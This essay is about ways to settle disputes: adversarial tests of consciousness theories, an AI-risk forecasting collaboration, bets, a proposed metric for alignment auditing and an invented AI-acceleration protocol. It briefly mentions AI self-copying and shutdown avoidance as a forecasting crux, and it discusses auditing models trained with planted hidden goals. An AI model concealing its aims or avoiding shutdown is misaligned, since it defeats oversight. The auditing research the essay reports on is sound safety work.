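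Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and the criteria for passing, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

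Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results two years later in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, seen from the front or the side, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot occasional targets, so most pictures required no response. The teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the first two groups, the researchers tuned their methods on a third of the usable data and ran the registered tests on the rest.

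| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | The prefrontal cortex holds its category and orientation | The back of the brain holds the most, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both areas held the category, but the prefrontal cortex showed little or no sign of orientation and added nothing |
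| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts as predicted, while 25 of 657 at the back tracked the duration |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex, briefly, with areas that respond to faces or objects | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The registered measure supported neither theory |

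An exploratory measure did find brief links with the prefrontal cortex, as the workspace theory predicted. Ferrante and colleagues still considered the missing second burst the biggest problem for that theory, and the lack of lasting synchrony the biggest problem for its rival.

Neither side conceded. Dehaene replied that participants had probably stopped thinking about each picture before it vanished, so they never consciously noticed it disappear. Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly blamed the missing synchrony on sparse electrode coverage, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than the registered ones.

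Each reply blames an auxiliary assumption, but the replies are not equally strong. The consortium itself had acknowledged the sparse coverage. Dehaene's explanation is harder to judge because the experiment never measured how long people stayed aware of a picture. A pre-registered check of that duration could have shown whether his explanation was justified.

Ferrante and colleagues also pointed out that they could test only each theory's proposed location in the brain, not its mathematical or computational core. A theorist can therefore change the location and keep the core. A later defence of the workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture in the study was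 clearly visible. This is a fair point about the theory, but its supporters had helped to choose the predictions that failed.

The plan had criteria for each prediction but no formula for combining the results into a verdict. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict, invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and called for a quantitative way of doing so. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still list the prefrontal burst, which they call ignition, as a well-established signature of consciousness. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, by contrast, concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact and that the more important lesson concerns the measurements.

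The collaboration did produce a better next test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include supporters of each theory, describes follow-up experiments in monkeys and mice. In the human study, researchers could only record brain activity, but in animals they can also interfere with a brain area and see what changes.

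### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

The nearest equivalent in AI is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two were experts.

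Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Their estimates of the risk hardly converged:

| | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same risk, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
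| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The participants looked for cruxes, which were questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the other participants would be reassured if none did. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from opposite sides by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

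Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.12% and the chance of a yes at 10% can't consistently believe that a yes would raise the risk above 1.2%, because 10% of 1.2% is already the whole 0.12%. A finding could raise that person's estimate to 10% only if they had given it at most a 1.2% chance. So an indicator that a firm sceptic considers reasonably likely can't bring the two sides close together.

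Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes. The sceptics and the worried group both already expected very capable AI, so a rising capability index would not show which group was right. They disagreed more about how soon AI would outperform people at everything, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

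The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics had left out the first claim in the worried group's summary of its own view, that survival requires many things to go right. The study also can't show how typical the groups are, because it had 22 participants and many of the worried ones were recruited through the effective altruism movement.

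Even the best cruxes may be hard to judge. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked whether the crux about self-copying meant an AI that restarts copies of itself when someone switches one off, or an AI that can break into secure private computing clusters. The second is much harder, so a finding in 2030 could satisfy the first reading but not the second.

The study was published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned to larger surveys, including a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that began in 2025. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, objected that one question made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for none of these. Readers also found that the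 institute had misreported what the question measured. It had asked people to predict a later judgement by others, not to give their own probability. The institute revised its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

A newer round of the same survey, in May and June 2026, addresses part of the problem. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated many risks under specific scenarios for AI progress. Their estimates record how much each forecaster thinks fast progress would change the risks, before anyone knows how fast progress will be.

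### Bets and dated forecasts

Betting forces people to agree on a date, a threshold and a judge. Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that neuroscientists would find the seat of consciousness in the brain by 2023. Koch lost and conceded, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts, but he did not give up integrated information theory. The bet was about what the field would establish by 2023, so losing it did not show that the theory was false.

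Public forecasts about AI can work much the same way. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% probability that a frontier model would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026, and offered such numbers as a clear basis for disagreement. Scores depend on the scaffold, so anyone betting on one would also have to agree on who runs the test and how.

Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of a yes at 40%. If Khoja had paid the sceptic 60 cents for a promise of a dollar on a yes, Khoja would have expected to gain 25 cents and the sceptic 20, so both would have had a reason to accept. But one outcome is weak evidence about which of them understands AI better. An onlooker who had trusted them equally would put the chance that it is Khoja at 68% after a yes and 20% after a no. Several independent questions would give much stronger evidence.

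Forecasters have already got some predictions of this kind wrong. You On AI's online guide *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, in a 2025 follow-up to the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters were found to have given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then happened. The experts had underestimated progress too. This is a good reason to trust both groups less on the speed of AI progress. It bears less directly on the risk by 2100, since someone who misjudges benchmark progress can still be right about whether high scores lead to catastrophe.

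### A shared metric for alignment auditing

Some researchers want a shared metric so that a field can tell whether it is making progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes one for alignment auditing, the work of searching an AI model for hidden goals and bad behaviour. Researchers first train a model to have a known flaw. They then give an AI agent various tools, measure how often it finds the flaw, and count a tool as useful if it raises the agent's success rate.

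Marks, who works on such agents at Anthropic, argues that alignment researchers otherwise can't tell which approaches are working and so defer to a few senior people. In Anthropic's tests, tools for examining a model's inner workings and for searching its training data helped most.

Richard Ngo replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they steer people in the wrong direction. He thinks great advances bring new concepts that nobody can score on the old scale. If physicists had adopted a progress metric after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later, since they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. Ngo would rather young researchers learn to judge the work themselves.

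Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, so the remaining disagreement was about whether this metric is a good one. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models are unlike the dangerous ones. Simple questioning often catches present-day models because they are poor at hiding their aims, but Greenblatt didn't expect it to work on the models that matter most. Fabien Roger expected most tools to succeed nearly always or hardly ever against a given flaw, which would make a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% unimportant. Roger thought the hard part was building good test models.

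Marks accepted that last point. One such model had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, though Marks thought the next would take 1.5 to 3. The team had only one good test model for open-ended audits, so it had used that model both to develop and to evaluate the agent.

The metric could already settle a narrow dispute, such as whether a given tool helps an agent find a given planted flaw. If Roger is right, the answer will often be clear enough that nobody needs to argue about a threshold. Whether better scores mean that auditors would catch a dangerous model is a separate question. Ngo and Greenblatt have not agreed to use the metric to answer it, and Marks also wants tests based on flaws that arose naturally.

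### A protocol for acceleration

The dispute over whether AI progress is speeding up could come closer to being settled, because both sides already use the same index, the ECI. The protocol below is invented for illustration. One side expects the frontier ECI to keep rising by about 14 points a year, its rate since September 2024, and the other expects that rate to double to 28.

| Item | What the two sides agree before 1 January 2027 |
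|---|---|
| Measure | The ECI, with its benchmarks, their difficulties and slopes, and its anchors frozen on that day |
| Starting value | 170, where the old trend line stands on 1 January 2027 |
| Result | The score of the best publicly available model on 1 January 2028 |
| Threshold | A gain of 17 points or less (187 or below) counts as steady; 25 or more (195 or above) counts as doubled; anything between counts for neither |
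| Missing scores | The model needs four scores between 10% and 90%. If it has fewer, the judge uses a sealed reserve of harder tests already placed on the scale. If that fails, there is no result |
| Second index | METR's 50% time horizon, which counts as doubled in pace if it doubles at least 3.6 times in the year |
| Judge | One organisation, named by both sides, which runs every test |
| Grounds for voiding | Leaked questions, or errors in more than 5% of a checked sample |

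Epoch's prediction for November 2026 had an interval of about five points on either side, which suggests a typical error of three points. With errors of that size, a steady trend would give a score above 187 about 16% of the time but would almost never reach 195. A doubled trend would be just as unlikely to end at 187 or below. The protocol will therefore sometimes be inconclusive, but its result should seldom favour the wrong side.

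The starting value matters more than it seems to. Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 174 in November, six points above the line. If the two sides measured from that record, steady growth would lead to 188, which supports neither side according to the table.

Freezing the index prevents new tests from creating a bend in the trend, but the best models may soon saturate most of the old tests. The sealed reserve is for that case, and the judge has to calibrate it on existing models before the year begins.

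The time horizon is a useful second index because METR measures it on largely different tasks. It would double 2.4 times in a year at a doubling time of five months, and 4.8 times at twice that pace, so the threshold is the midpoint, 3.6 doublings. But both measures are weighted towards programming tasks, so their agreement would be weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

| Outcome | What it would show | What it would leave open |
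|---|---|---|
| Both measures doubled in pace | Models improved about twice as fast on these tests that year | Whether AI caused the speed-up, whether it will last, and whether it extends to other work |
| Only the ECI doubled in pace | Scores on the ECI's tests sped up | Whether general capability did |
| Only the time horizon doubled in pace | Models became able to do much longer tasks | Why the ECI missed the change |
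| ECI steady, time horizon below its threshold | The pace of public models did not double that year | Whether it rose by a smaller amount, and how fast unreleased models improved |
| ECI between the thresholds | Neither prediction was accurate | Whether the pace rose moderately or chance moved the score |
| No valid score | The frozen tests were too easy or had other faults | The whole dispute |

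Establishing what caused a speed-up would require different evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmark results may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. They propose 14 other metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. They also want companies to measure whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. The protocol would not detect a difference between the two.

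Before the year starts, each side should also write down what it would believe after each outcome. Someone who thinks AI is already doubling the pace of research might give that a probability of 70% now, 85% if both measures double in pace, and 40% if neither does. If another participant's probability would be the same after every outcome, the two disagree about something other than the speed of progress, and they would do better to look for a different test.
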